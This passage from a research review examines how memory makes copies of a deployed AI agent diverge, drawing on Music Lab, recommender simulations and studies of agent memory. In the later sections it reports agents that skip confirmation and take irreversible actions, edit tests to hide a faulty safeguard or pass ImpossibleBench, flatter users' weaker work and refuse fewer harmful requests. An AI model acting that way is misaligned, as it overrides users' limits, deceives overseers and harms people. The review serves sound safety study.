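The second experiment made the influence stronger. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, compared the two:

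| Measure | Grid in random order | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor listened to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor listened to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality of downloads between songs (Gini coefficient, from 0 for equal shares to 1) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Difference between worlds | Above the noise floor | About 50% larger than with the grid |

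Inequality clearly rose, and every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any world in the first. The evidence that stronger influence also made the worlds differ more from each other is weaker. The 50% increase in that difference had a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The share of female visitors also rose from 36% to 74% between the experiments, so the layout was not the only difference.

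The difference between worlds had levelled off by the end of each experiment, and the researchers doubted that more visitors would have changed it much. The Pólya urn likewise settles at a random share instead of slowly returning to a common one. In a loop like this, a retailer's branches would never even out on their own.

A third experiment shows the effect of different users alongside that of chance. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older and more international than the first visitors, and assigned them to two worlds and an independent group. The worlds again differed by more than the noise floor. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but with the new visitors it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Chance probably explains why a song does well in one world and badly in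 another with similar visitors, but the audience is the more likely explanation when a song does better in both worlds of a new audience. Separating the two effects requires several worlds for each kind of audience, and most organisations have only one copy of an agent at each site.

The new visitors' worlds seemed to differ less than those in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that this was because the new visitors listened to about seven songs each, compared with three or four, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. People who try songs from further down the list add evidence that the ranking did not select, which resembles the effect of residents' reports on the policing loop.

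Someone can also create the early differences deliberately. *Leading the Herd Astray* inverted the true popularity of songs in a similar music market with 12,207 participants and showed visitors the false figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A few misleading entries early in a copy's memory might also become true over time, whether they got there by chance or somebody planted them.

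### Recommenders that train on their own results

The sorted list in Music Lab was a crude recommender system. Commercial recommenders fit a model to records of what people bought or played, and retrain it regularly. Many of those choices followed a recommendation, so the system learns partly from its own earlier output. Researchers have studied this loop mostly in simulation, because companies rarely share their data or let outsiders experiment on their customers.

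*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports an influential early simulation in which several kinds of recommender suggested items to 100 simulated users with fixed tastes. It measures how alike two users had become with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one of them had chosen. Because people with similar tastes should have some overlap, it compares the result with what the same users would have chosen under ideal recommendations.

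When the recommenders trained only once, similar users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, users grew more alike than their tastes justified, and the extra similarity brought them no benefit. The users whose choices overlapped most with their nearest neighbour's tended to be the worst served. Every recommender had this effect except one that made random suggestions.

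The simulated users in that study had invented tastes. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the purchase histories of 2,191 real Amazon customers. They simulated two further years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month, and varied how often customers followed its suggestions, from never to always.

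The effect depended on the algorithm. With LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between customers and products, the average similarity between customers was 110% higher when they always followed the suggestions than when they never did. By then it was recommending only the 20 most popular items. With NeuMF, a neural network that made the most accurate predictions of those tested, similarity was 33% lower. So even with the same starting data and monthly retraining, a feedback loop doesn't have to make users more alike.

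The group's next study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening records from the music service Last.fm and tested eight algorithms. On the Amazon data, three of the algorithms more than doubled similarity between no use of the suggestions and full use. On the Last.fm data, where listeners had far more artists to choose from, the largest rise was about 15%.

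The 2026 study also revised an earlier conclusion. In the 2025 study, customers who relied more on recommendations ended up spreading their purchases more evenly across products, which looked like a gain in variety. When Barlacchi and colleagues followed the simulated customers month by month, variety fell over time at every level of reliance. It only started higher when customers relied more on recommendations. Variety fell even when nobody followed the recommender, so some of the decline probably came from the simulated customers' own habits. In the simulation, 40% of the items that customers considered without help came from their past favourites.

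A single measurement at the end would not have shown the decline. The retailer could miss a decline at the refund desk in the same way if it compared two versions of its agent only once, after six months, because the version with the better figures could still be getting worse.

### Alike within one system, different between two

These simulations measured how alike the users of one system became. They did not measure whether two systems with the same starting point grow apart, which can happen even as the users within each system become more alike.

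The Leeds and Bristol copies can each become more consistent while agreeing less with each other. Suppose that at launch both approve half of the borderline late claims. Two customers with such claims then receive the same answer 50% of the time, whether or not they go to the same branch. A year later, Leeds approves 90% of these claims and Bristol 10%. Two customers at the same branch now receive the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but two customers at different branches do so only 18% of the time.

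If both branches had moved to 90%, the figure within each branch would still be 82%, but the figure between them would also be 82%. Measurements within a branch cannot distinguish the two outcomes. A manager who checks whether the Leeds copy treats Leeds customers alike will find an improvement in either case.

Chaney and colleagues and both Barlacchi studies measured similarity between users within a system, so their results show homogenisation but not whether separate systems would come to recommend different things. The studies do contain much of what that comparison would need. Chaney and colleagues ran each simulation with ten sets of random numbers but averaged the results. Barlacchi and colleagues ran each setting three times in 2025 and five times in 2026 to allow for chance. Checking whether the same products ranked highest in every run would show how path dependent the recommenders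 are. The urn suggests that the runs might differ only a little, since they all started from the same months of real purchases.

Evidence from live systems has the same gap. Barlacchi and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Lee and Hosanagar (2018) on an online retail platform, in which recommendations widened the range of products that individual customers bought but narrowed the range that customers bought as a group. The experiments covered only one platform, so they do not show whether a second platform with the same software would have narrowed to the same products.

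An outside auditor can get closer by opening several accounts with identical details on one service, giving each a different viewing history, and comparing what the service then recommends. Each account stands in for a copy of the agent, and its history for that copy's memory. The auditor would also need pairs of accounts with the same history, because recommendations vary even between identical accounts. This audit would measure how strongly recommendations depend on a history the auditor chose, but not whether small chance differences grow. To test that, the auditor would have to start the accounts with the same history, let each follow its own recommendations by the same rule, and see whether they end up in different places.

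Music Lab did measure the difference between systems against a proper noise floor. It is the clearest experimental evidence here that one loop, started several times under the same conditions, can end in different places. But people made the decisions, and the loop's memory was a list of download counts rather than written lessons.

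## How does an agent's own memory amplify small early differences?

Suppose the Leeds and Bristol copies received the same claims in the same order, from customers who behaved the same way. Any difference between the copies would then start with the random choice of words, not with local data, and only the notes each copy wrote could make it last.

Researchers have run experiments like this on web-browsing tasks, puzzles and simulated household chores, but not on a deployed fleet. Few of them measure how much identical runs diverge. The rest show a mechanism that could make copies diverge, without testing whether it does.

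### Three identical runs

The most direct measurement comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They tested two methods that let an agent learn from its own work:

- With Agent Workflow Memory, a model writes down a short procedure after a success, such as the clicks that lead to a list of a project's contributors. The software adds every stored procedure to the agent's input on all later tasks.
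- With ReasoningBank, the model writes up to three general lessons after each task, whether the agent succeeded or failed. The software later retrieves only the lessons most relevant to the task.

The agents worked through three sets of web-browsing tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that depend partly on images. The third set was 267 tasks from SCUBA, which covers work done in customer-management software. For each method and set, the researchers ran the agent three times, starting each run with an empty memory and using the same model (GPT-5-mini) and the same tasks in the same order. They also told the model that wrote the notes whether each attempt had passed the test's check, which is much more reliable feedback than a refund agent would have.

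The agent's results varied between runs even without memory. It solved 54.8% of the WebArena tasks on an average run, 65.4% in at least one of three runs, and 43.3% in all three, so it solved 22% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

The three sets divide into 12 parts, so testing both methods on each part gives 24 cases. In 17 of them, the pass rate varied more between runs with memory than without it. In 11, the standard deviation rose by more than half. The table shows the gap between the best and worst of the three runs, in percentage points, for six of the 12 parts.

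| Part of the test (number of tasks) | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, shopping (187) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| WebArena, shop administration (182) | 2.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| WebArena, GitLab (180) | 4.4 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| WebArena, map (109) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| WebArena, several sites at once (48) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| SCUBA, administrators (158) | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

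The largest gap, 10.4 points, amounts to only five tasks out of 48.

Memory doesn't need to have a large effect on any single task to produce gaps like these. If σ² is the average variance of a single task's result, the variance of the pass rate over N tasks is σ²/N when the results are independent, as they are without memory. A shared memory links the results, because one bad note can spoil several tasks and one good note can rescue several. If the average correlation between two tasks' results is ρ, the variance becomes

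(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 180 tasks and a correlation of just 0.01, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard deviation 1.7 times as large. Ye and colleagues observed about the same rise with ReasoningBank on the GitLab tasks, where the standard deviation went from 2.0 to 3.3 points.

### How firm is the result?

Three runs give only a rough estimate of variance. If the true standard deviation were 2 points, estimates from three runs would fall between 0.3 and 3.8 points in 95% of experiments. Even if memory had no effect, the measured variance would be higher with memory in about half of the 24 cases. If the cases were independent, chance would produce 17 or more increases about 3% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because both methods share the same baseline runs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

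The study's results for two shuffled task orders are less clear. Memory increased the variance in only 17 of 36 cases, but the increases were larger than the decreases, so the average variance was still about twice the baseline, as in the default order.

Ye and colleagues also ran ReasoningBank and the baseline three more times on WebArena, in the default order. With six runs each, ReasoningBank had the higher standard deviation in five of the six parts. On the shopping tasks, the gap between its best and worst runs grew from 3.2 to 8.0 points, while the baseline's grew from 3.7 to 4.3. Adding runs can't shrink such a gap, so the comparison with the baseline matters more than the growth.

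The effect also depends on the model. In 12 comparisons per model on WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in eight with GPT-5-mini, seven with GPT-OSS-120B and five with Gemini-2.5-Pro. A different memory system, which keeps the agent's notes in files that a model can edit freely, increased the variance in 10 of 16 cases on office tasks.

These results make amplification likely for some agents, but they don't establish it as a general rule. Runs with memory often ended with more widely spread scores, but a single score per run doesn't show whether the gap was still growing at the last task, or whether two runs with equal scores had solved the same tasks.

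### How one estimate became a habit

ReasoningBank's runs on the map tasks show how the effects of a chance event can spread. In one task, the agent must determine whether a driver can get from Pittsburgh Airport to Duquesne University within an hour.

1. The map site's directions page failed to load properly, so the agent could not read a driving time from it.
2. The agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's web address. It then used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, and got 21.7 km.
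3. It multiplied the distance by 1.3 to allow for the route of the roads, tried several plausible speeds, and answered yes, with a typical estimate of 20 to 40 minutes.
4. The test's check required only the word "yes", so the answer passed.
5. The model wrote a note that recommended this method as a "robust routing fallback" whenever directions fail to load.
6. On later travel tasks, the software retrieved notes about the formula and the agent used it again. The estimate was sometimes right, and each success could lead to another note in its favour.

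The formula entered memory at different points in different runs, apparently by chance. The earlier it appeared, the more often the agent retrieved and used it in later tasks, partly because a note written on the tenth task can influence more later tasks than one written on the ninetieth. But if each success adds another note, the process also resembles a Pólya urn, where drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

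On the map tasks, ReasoningBank's average pass rate was 48.6%, compared with 53.2% without memory, and the gap between its best and worst runs was three times as large. Ye and colleagues suggest that habits such as the haversine estimate contributed to the variance. To confirm this, they would have to stop partway through a run and do the remaining tasks both with the note and with it deleted.

Other notes arose from misunderstandings. When a task asked the agent to show something for teeth grinding, it gave medical advice instead of finding a mouth guard in the shop. After failing, it stored a lesson about asking patients for more details. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the check accepted only "0". The agent concluded that it missed something and stored a note about searching other accounts. A refund copy could learn a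 wrong lesson in the same way if a manager marked a correct refusal as a mistake. The researchers read only some of the notes by hand, so the share of faulty notes is unknown.

### Following remembered cases

The haversine habit depended on the agent repeating what it had done in a similar case. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* measured this tendency, called experience following, in three agents: one that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a task resembled the case retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

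An agent's past can therefore influence it more as its memory fills. When the agent has only a few stored cases, the closest match to a new claim may be poor, so it has to rely more on its own reasoning. Once it has thousands, it can usually find a close match and tends to copy it.

The outcome then depends on which cases the software keeps. The researchers started each agent with 100 to 180 stored cases and compared four rules for adding more. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent succeeded at.

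| Cases added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing, though the difference was only slight for network attacks. To find out whether stored errors were responsible, the researchers reran the driving agent and replaced each stored output with the correct one when the software retrieved it. The corrected agent did better at once. When the uncorrected agent stored everything, or everything that a language model approved, it fell further behind the corrected one as the run continued.

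Deleting cases helped only when the software could judge them well. One rule deleted any case that the software had retrieved several times with poor results. When results were judged against known answers, the rule raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them, the rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model's mistakes could lead to useful cases being deleted. A simpler rule, which deleted rarely retrieved cases, shrank the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 cases to 302 without reducing its accuracy.

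These experiments compared ways of managing memory, not repeated runs of one agent. They show how an early error could persist in a copy, but not how often different errors would persist in two copies.

### Repeating choices more than people do

Agents with memory can also repeat themselves more than people would. In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on three models in 25 games and tasks from psychology experiments. They varied how much of the history each agent could see and compared the agents' behaviour with that of human participants.

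In one game, the player chooses a first door and then makes another choice that may bring a reward. Agents without memory repeated their previous first choice 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the model, while agents with the full history in their input did so 67% to 96% of the time. A neural network trained on human players repeated its choice about 49% of the time. When the game had reversed the goal, agents based on two of the models still repeated their choice after a rewarded round 81% to 99% of the time under most memory settings, while people did so 25% of the time.

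Repetition can also be a sign of learning. In a card game where some decks pay better in the long run, agents with the full history switched decks on 3% to 20% of turns, compared with 52% for people. But they also picked the better decks 70% to 91% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Repetition makes copies more alike if they all settle on the same good deck, and keeps them apart only if they settle on different choices.

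At the refund desk, the claims that matter most are those where both answers are defensible, because two copies could easily settle on different ones. But Cao and colleagues compared agents with people and wiped the memory after each run. They didn't measure how runs differ from each other, so their study is evidence for persistence but not for divergence.

### Rules that return after deletion

Suppose the Leeds copy has stored the rule "approve any late claim that comes with an explanation" and has approved ten claims because of it. If an engineer deletes the rule, the records of those ten approvals remain, and the model may infer the rule from them again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

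To look for this effect, the researchers recorded each new rule's ancestors, meaning the stored rules the agent had seen during the attempts that led to it. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it used the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than those without one, by up to 55 percentage points. This is only an association. The agent might use certain rules more often on difficult tasks, where it also fails more often, so both old and new rules could be flagged without causing the failures.

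A separate test on 30 tasks showed that a rule's content can affect the agent directly. The agent solved 40% of the tasks with correct rules, 20% with incorrect rules and 23% with no rules. The test did not measure whether the agent would later write the incorrect rules again.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores records of what the agent did and how it turned out, but no rules. For each new task, the software retrieves a few similar records and either gives them to the agent unchanged or has a model turn them into advice for that task. Afterwards, the software discards any advice and keeps a record of the attempt.

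The researchers tested this with three models on text versions of household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments. After each agent had gone through ten rounds of learning, they measured its success on new tasks.

| What the software keeps | Average success over nine settings |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
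| Rules only | 49.0% |

In a more direct comparison, the agent received the same kind of advice, and the software either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it raised success in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

Better average performance doesn't necessarily keep copies behaving alike, though. Each setting had three runs, which give a rough measure of the spread between them. Compared with an agent that stored only rules, Anti-Persistence had a smaller spread in four of the nine settings, a larger one in four, and the same in one. Mistakes can still persist because a record made under bad advice remains in memory and can influence later advice.

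### The order in which cases arrive

Even if two branches received the same claims over a year, they would not receive them in the same order. WebArena's default order puts easy tasks first. The agent without memory passes about 75% of the early tasks but under 40% of those after about the 150th, so an agent that learns as it goes can collect many successes before it reaches the hard ones.

In this order, ReasoningBank raised the average pass rate from 54.8% without memory to 56.3%, a gain within the range of chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the rate fell to 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another, on average about 4.5 points below the rate without memory. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the baseline in every order, while Agent Workflow Memory lost about two points in the shuffled orders.

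The two shuffled WebArena orders produced overall scores less than a point apart. Branches that all received claims in random order might therefore have similar average results, even though each did worse than it would have without a memory. But on the map tasks alone, the two orders differed by about five points. A branch that opened in a quiet month and saw mostly simple claims first could also differ from one that opened just after Christmas.

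Order can matter even when every stored example is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-5.4 to summarise correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles that it could solve without memory. After ten rounds, it could still solve all 19 when it had summarised the solutions together, but only ten when it had rewritten its notes after each puzzle. The researchers suggest that early summaries shape later ones, so small errors build up with each rewrite.

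Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, offer a way to measure the effect of a history. They give an agent the same test task q again and again between other tasks, without letting it learn from q. Its expected score on q after a history H is

P(H) = E[ score on q | the agent has worked through H ]

The agent is path dependent if changing the content or order of H changes P. Yang and colleagues tested eight agents after five helpful warm-up tasks, then gave each agent a history made up mostly of tasks likely to help with q or mostly of tasks likely to interfere with it.

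On programming tasks, a simple system that retrieves similar past attempts scored an average of 11.5 points below its post-warm-up score with the helpful history and 18.1 points below it with the interfering one. On tool-use tasks, the shortfalls were almost equal, at 4.9 and 4.6 points. How much the history mattered therefore depended on the kind of work. Yang and colleagues chose the histories, so their results show how much a given difference in experience matters, not whether identical copies would develop such a difference by chance.

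Some of the damage from shuffling came from notes that the agent could never use. The model that wrote ReasoningBank's notes did not know that the agent could only use a browser, and kept recommending other software tools. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, which could leave the agent waiting for an answer until its time ran out. Ye and colleagues gave the model three kinds of extra information:

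- what the test's check required and which parts of the answer had failed;
- error messages from the browser, such as a failed attempt to fill in a box;
- instructions not to recommend outside tools, other websites or requests for confirmation.

With all three, the pass rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and from 50.7% to 51.8% in the other. The researchers calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but both rates remained below the 54.8% that the agent achieved without memory. A retailer could easily supply error messages and a list of things its agent cannot do, but it has no answer key for a claim that depends on how the word "reasonable" is interpreted.

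### When memory does not separate copies

A memory can also cause common drift, in which all copies change in the same way. Zhang and colleagues repeated their puzzle experiment ten times on 33 puzzles, each of which the model had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. After ten rounds of rewriting its notes, the model's average success rate had fallen from 58.5% to 38.5%, and it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs with memory. The standard deviation between runs hardly changed, from 5.4 points to 5.3.

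One likely reason is that the model summarised the same correct solutions in every run, so its own lucky or unlucky attempts never entered its memory. *MemCode* (2026) reports a test in which a system's own attempts also stayed out of its memory. The system stored facts from long conversations and then answered questions about them. Over six runs, its scores differed by at most 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540. The system ran at temperature zero, so it is only loosely comparable to Ye and colleagues' agents, but the result fits the idea that memory makes copies diverge mainly when it is built from their own actions.

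Even then, good feedback can make copies behave more alike again. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) tests an agent that learns from its results which memory operations to use, such as searching its memory again or adding a stored plan to its input. It compares three starting points on 134 simulated household tasks: helpful initial values, neutral ones, and the helpful values with their signs reversed. Success on the first 30 tasks was 46.7%, 33.3% and 26.7%, respectively. On the remaining tasks it was 74.0%, 73.1% and 71.2%, so the gap between the helpful and reversed values shrank from 20 points to less than three.

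In that simulation, a task such as putting a heated egg on a table either succeeds or fails, so failures correct a bad starting point. Handling a late refund has no such test, so customers' ratings in Leeds and the manager's approval in Bristol can each reinforce what the copy there already does.

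## How do different users and local tasks change how a copy applies the same criteria?

Most of the experiments described so far gave every copy the same cases, so differences between copies arose by chance. Real branches differ from the first day. One may have customers who plead, another may have a manager who complains about waste, and a third may sell mostly phones. As a result, each copy stores different notes in its memory, and those notes can change how it applies the same written criteria. The evidence for this comes from controlled experiments, most with scripted or simulated users. One used two weeks of real conversations, but none compared copies working at real sites.

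### A kind note and a strict note

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, came closest to testing two branches with different customers. Their experiments have three steps:

1. An agent has a short, harmless session with a scripted user and writes a note about it.
2. The researchers start a fresh session and place the note, or a transcript of the first session, at the start of the agent's input.
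3. The agent receives a task to which the lesson of the first session should not apply.

The researchers compared the results with the same tasks done without memory. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In one version, the user had just been through something painful, such as failing an exam or losing a pet, and asked for kindness instead of advice. In another, the user was angry because lax feedback had let errors through, and wanted to hear about every fault. Each model wrote ten notes of each kind, then judged work that the user claimed as their own.

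| Note from the first session | Later result | Model | No memory | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Missed an error in the user's mathematics | Opus 4.7 | 15.6% | 21.8% |
| Kindness | Missed a fallacy in the user's argument | Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Kindness | Preferred the user's poem, which was the weaker one | Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| Strictness | Found a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60.5% |
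| Strictness | Preferred the user's poem, which was the stronger one | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

One user submitted a probability calculation that simplified 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. Without memory, Opus 4.7 missed the error in two of ten attempts, but it did so with nine of its ten kindness notes. Another user argued that a company could serve its existing customers and attract new ones at the same time. Without memory, the model praised the argument for avoiding a false choice. With each of the ten strictness notes, it claimed to find a flaw in the argument, and in one review it called the same point a straw man.

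Kindness notes had a modest effect on mathematics and logic, where the work is either right or wrong, and a much larger one on poems. They made all five Claude models 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to choose the user's weaker poem. Deciding whether a refund request is "reasonable" also takes judgement, so it may be closer to choosing a poem than to checking a sum. Strictness notes had large effects even on logic, perhaps because 92% of them contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with about 48% of the kindness notes. GPT-5.6 responded only slightly to strictness notes, but kindness notes raised its rate of choosing the user's weaker poem from 65% to 93%.

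Copies given the two kinds of note resemble copies with different local users. But Liang and colleagues tested kindness notes on flawed work and strictness notes on sound work, so their figures don't measure how often two such copies would disagree about the same item. Still, Opus 4.7 without memory finds flaws in only about 1% of sound arguments. Unless a kindness note made it harsher, a kind copy and a strict copy would disagree about roughly 60% of sound arguments.

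A user may reasonably want a gentler or blunter tone, but that preference doesn't change whether an argument is sound. A copy that judges the same argument differently to match the tone a user wants is therefore not making a legitimate local adaptation.

### Permission that outlasts its occasion

The retailer's criteria require every copy to pass claims above £200 to the branch manager. Suppose the Leeds manager is busy with a delivery and tells the copy not to bother asking about a £210 microwave. The copy could record this as permission for that microwave only, or for all large claims.

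Liang and colleagues tested this with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. It then received simulated tasks with far higher stakes, which a judge model rated at a median of 9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2 for the chores. The table shows how often the agent took an irreversible step without asking in 100 everyday tasks where the records contained a good reason to check with the user.

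| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

In one task, the user wants to cancel a home-care visit because the patient's family will be there. The records show that the visit includes eye drops and that the patient's son has no training in giving them. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 cancelled the visit in none of ten runs. With a note in memory from a session about deleting some test results, it cancelled in all ten. The note said that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

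The notes also made agents skip checks that would not have interrupted anyone. In another 100 tasks, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional test before acting. Sonnet 4.6 skipped the test less than 1% of the time without memory and at least 66% of the time with a note, although the user had only asked it to stop asking questions.

When users said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of the 575 notes limited the request to that one task, despite the word "here". With notes of this kind, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of runs, depending on the set of tasks.

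This experiment compares two copies more cleanly than the one with kind and strict users, because both conditions used the same tasks. A copy whose manager once waived a check would handle the same case very differently from a copy whose manager never did, at least on the older models.

### Notes written too broadly, and notes applied too broadly

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a harmless session can cause a later mistake. The agent may write a note that covers more than the user meant, or it may apply a note to situations the note does not cover. They define the difference with three sets of situations, where H is the history of the first session, m is the memory it left, and π is the agent:

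- sc(H) contains the situations in which the lesson of H is justified.
- sc(m) contains the situations that m covers as written.
- sc_π(m) contains the situations in which the agent acts on m.

A memory m is too broad if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). An agent applies m too broadly if it acts on m in a situation outside sc(m).

Their minimal example fits the microwave. Let c₀ be the microwave claim, and suppose that acting without the manager is right for c₀ and harmful for every other large claim. The copy could write either of two notes:

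m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

The dot means the note has lost its condition. With the full note, a copy that follows notes to the letter will act alone only on the microwave claim, but with the gist it will act alone on every large claim. For the next large claim x, the chance of a harmful action rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that x differs from the original case. If one large claim in 20 is like the microwave claim, 95% of the copy's decisions on large claims will be harmful. An engineer who checked the shortened note only against the microwave claim would find nothing wrong.

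There is evidence for both kinds of mistake. The researchers had a model compare 599 permission notes with the instructions behind them, using a five-level scale from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The model rated 93% of the notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

A transcript can't be too broad in this sense, because it records exactly what happened. Yet transcripts alone made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 act unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs, depending on the model and tasks. The effect was strongest when the agent had to carry out a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. On those tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note. The researchers don't know why batches have this effect.

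The second kind of mistake makes reading the notes a poor way to judge the risk. Notes that the model rated at or below the middle of the breadth scale still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% of theirs, but its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions on every set of tasks. So even if the Leeds copy's note mentions only the microwave, head office can't assume that the copy will consult the manager about a fridge.

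### Habits from local work

Local tasks can change a copy even if its users never express a preference. Suppose a software company gives each team a copy of a coding agent, and one team's copy spends its first weeks updating old tests. A test is a short program that checks whether another program behaves as it should. If someone changed the program on purpose but left the test as it was, updating the test is the right fix.

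Liang and colleagues had agents make ten such repairs and keep notes. The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the program was a faulty safeguard and the test correctly caught the fault. In one, a permission check gave unknown users administrator powers. The agent could not edit the safeguard, so it should have left the test failing and reported the problem. The researchers counted how often it instead changed the test so that it no longer revealed the fault.

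They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of software problems whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Model | Hid the faulty safeguard, no memory | Hid the faulty safeguard, with notes | Rise in cheating on ImpossibleBench with notes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 78% | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% | 16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 77% | 19 |
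| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 41% | 45 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 5% | 1 |

The instructions for ImpossibleBench forbid changing the tests, so these results show that memory can lead a copy to break a written rule that every copy shares. In one problem, Opus 4.8 first said its notes were about a different project. After the system rejected its solution, it decided that the problem matched its notes after all and edited the test. On this problem, it cheated in all six runs with notes and in one of six without. On another problem, Sonnet 5 dismissed the ban as standard wording and deleted the part of the test it could not satisfy.

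Fable 5, the strongest of the Claude models, cheated on ImpossibleBench at nearly the same rate with notes (19% of runs) as without memory (18%). But the researchers stopped each run after 300 messages and counted unfinished runs as honest. Among the runs that Fable 5 finished, cheating rose from 22% to 34%, though this comparison is also imperfect because notes may change which runs finish. Fable 5 changed much more on another task. With strictness notes, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

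More repairs did not always strengthen the habit. Opus 4.8 hid the fault in 7% of runs after one repair, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure rests on only six notes, so the rise and fall may reflect what those notes happened to contain. Two copies that did the same kind of local work could end up with notes that influence their behavior to very different degrees.

### Ordinary successes and stored refusals

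An agent that updates tests learns a habit that closely resembles the later mistake. Agents can also become less safe after work with no obvious connection to the danger.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the stored strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%. It completed 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter. Telling the agent to treat the stored strategies as references and make its own decision raised refusals only to 66.9%.

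The hand-written histories in the same study covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent had a record of calming anxious patients. When a patient said they had been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The same instruction about references reduced the average rate of harmful answers in these cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment, which suggests that the content of such memories is the cause. Agents based on seven models gathered notes from harmless web or household tasks and then received harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than they did without the notes. GPT-4o, for example, carried out 51% of the harmful web requests, up from 37%.

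To test whether the longer input alone caused the increase, the researchers removed the notes and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o's rate fell back to 38%, and four other models returned close to their starting points on those requests. The notes described how to complete tasks but included little about when to stop, and retrieving more of them made GPT-4o less safe.

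Part of the increase reflects greater skill. In some household tasks, the agent had previously failed to cause harm only because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and the notes corrected the format. The researchers read through the household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and attributed 18% to 39% of them to this correction, depending on the model.

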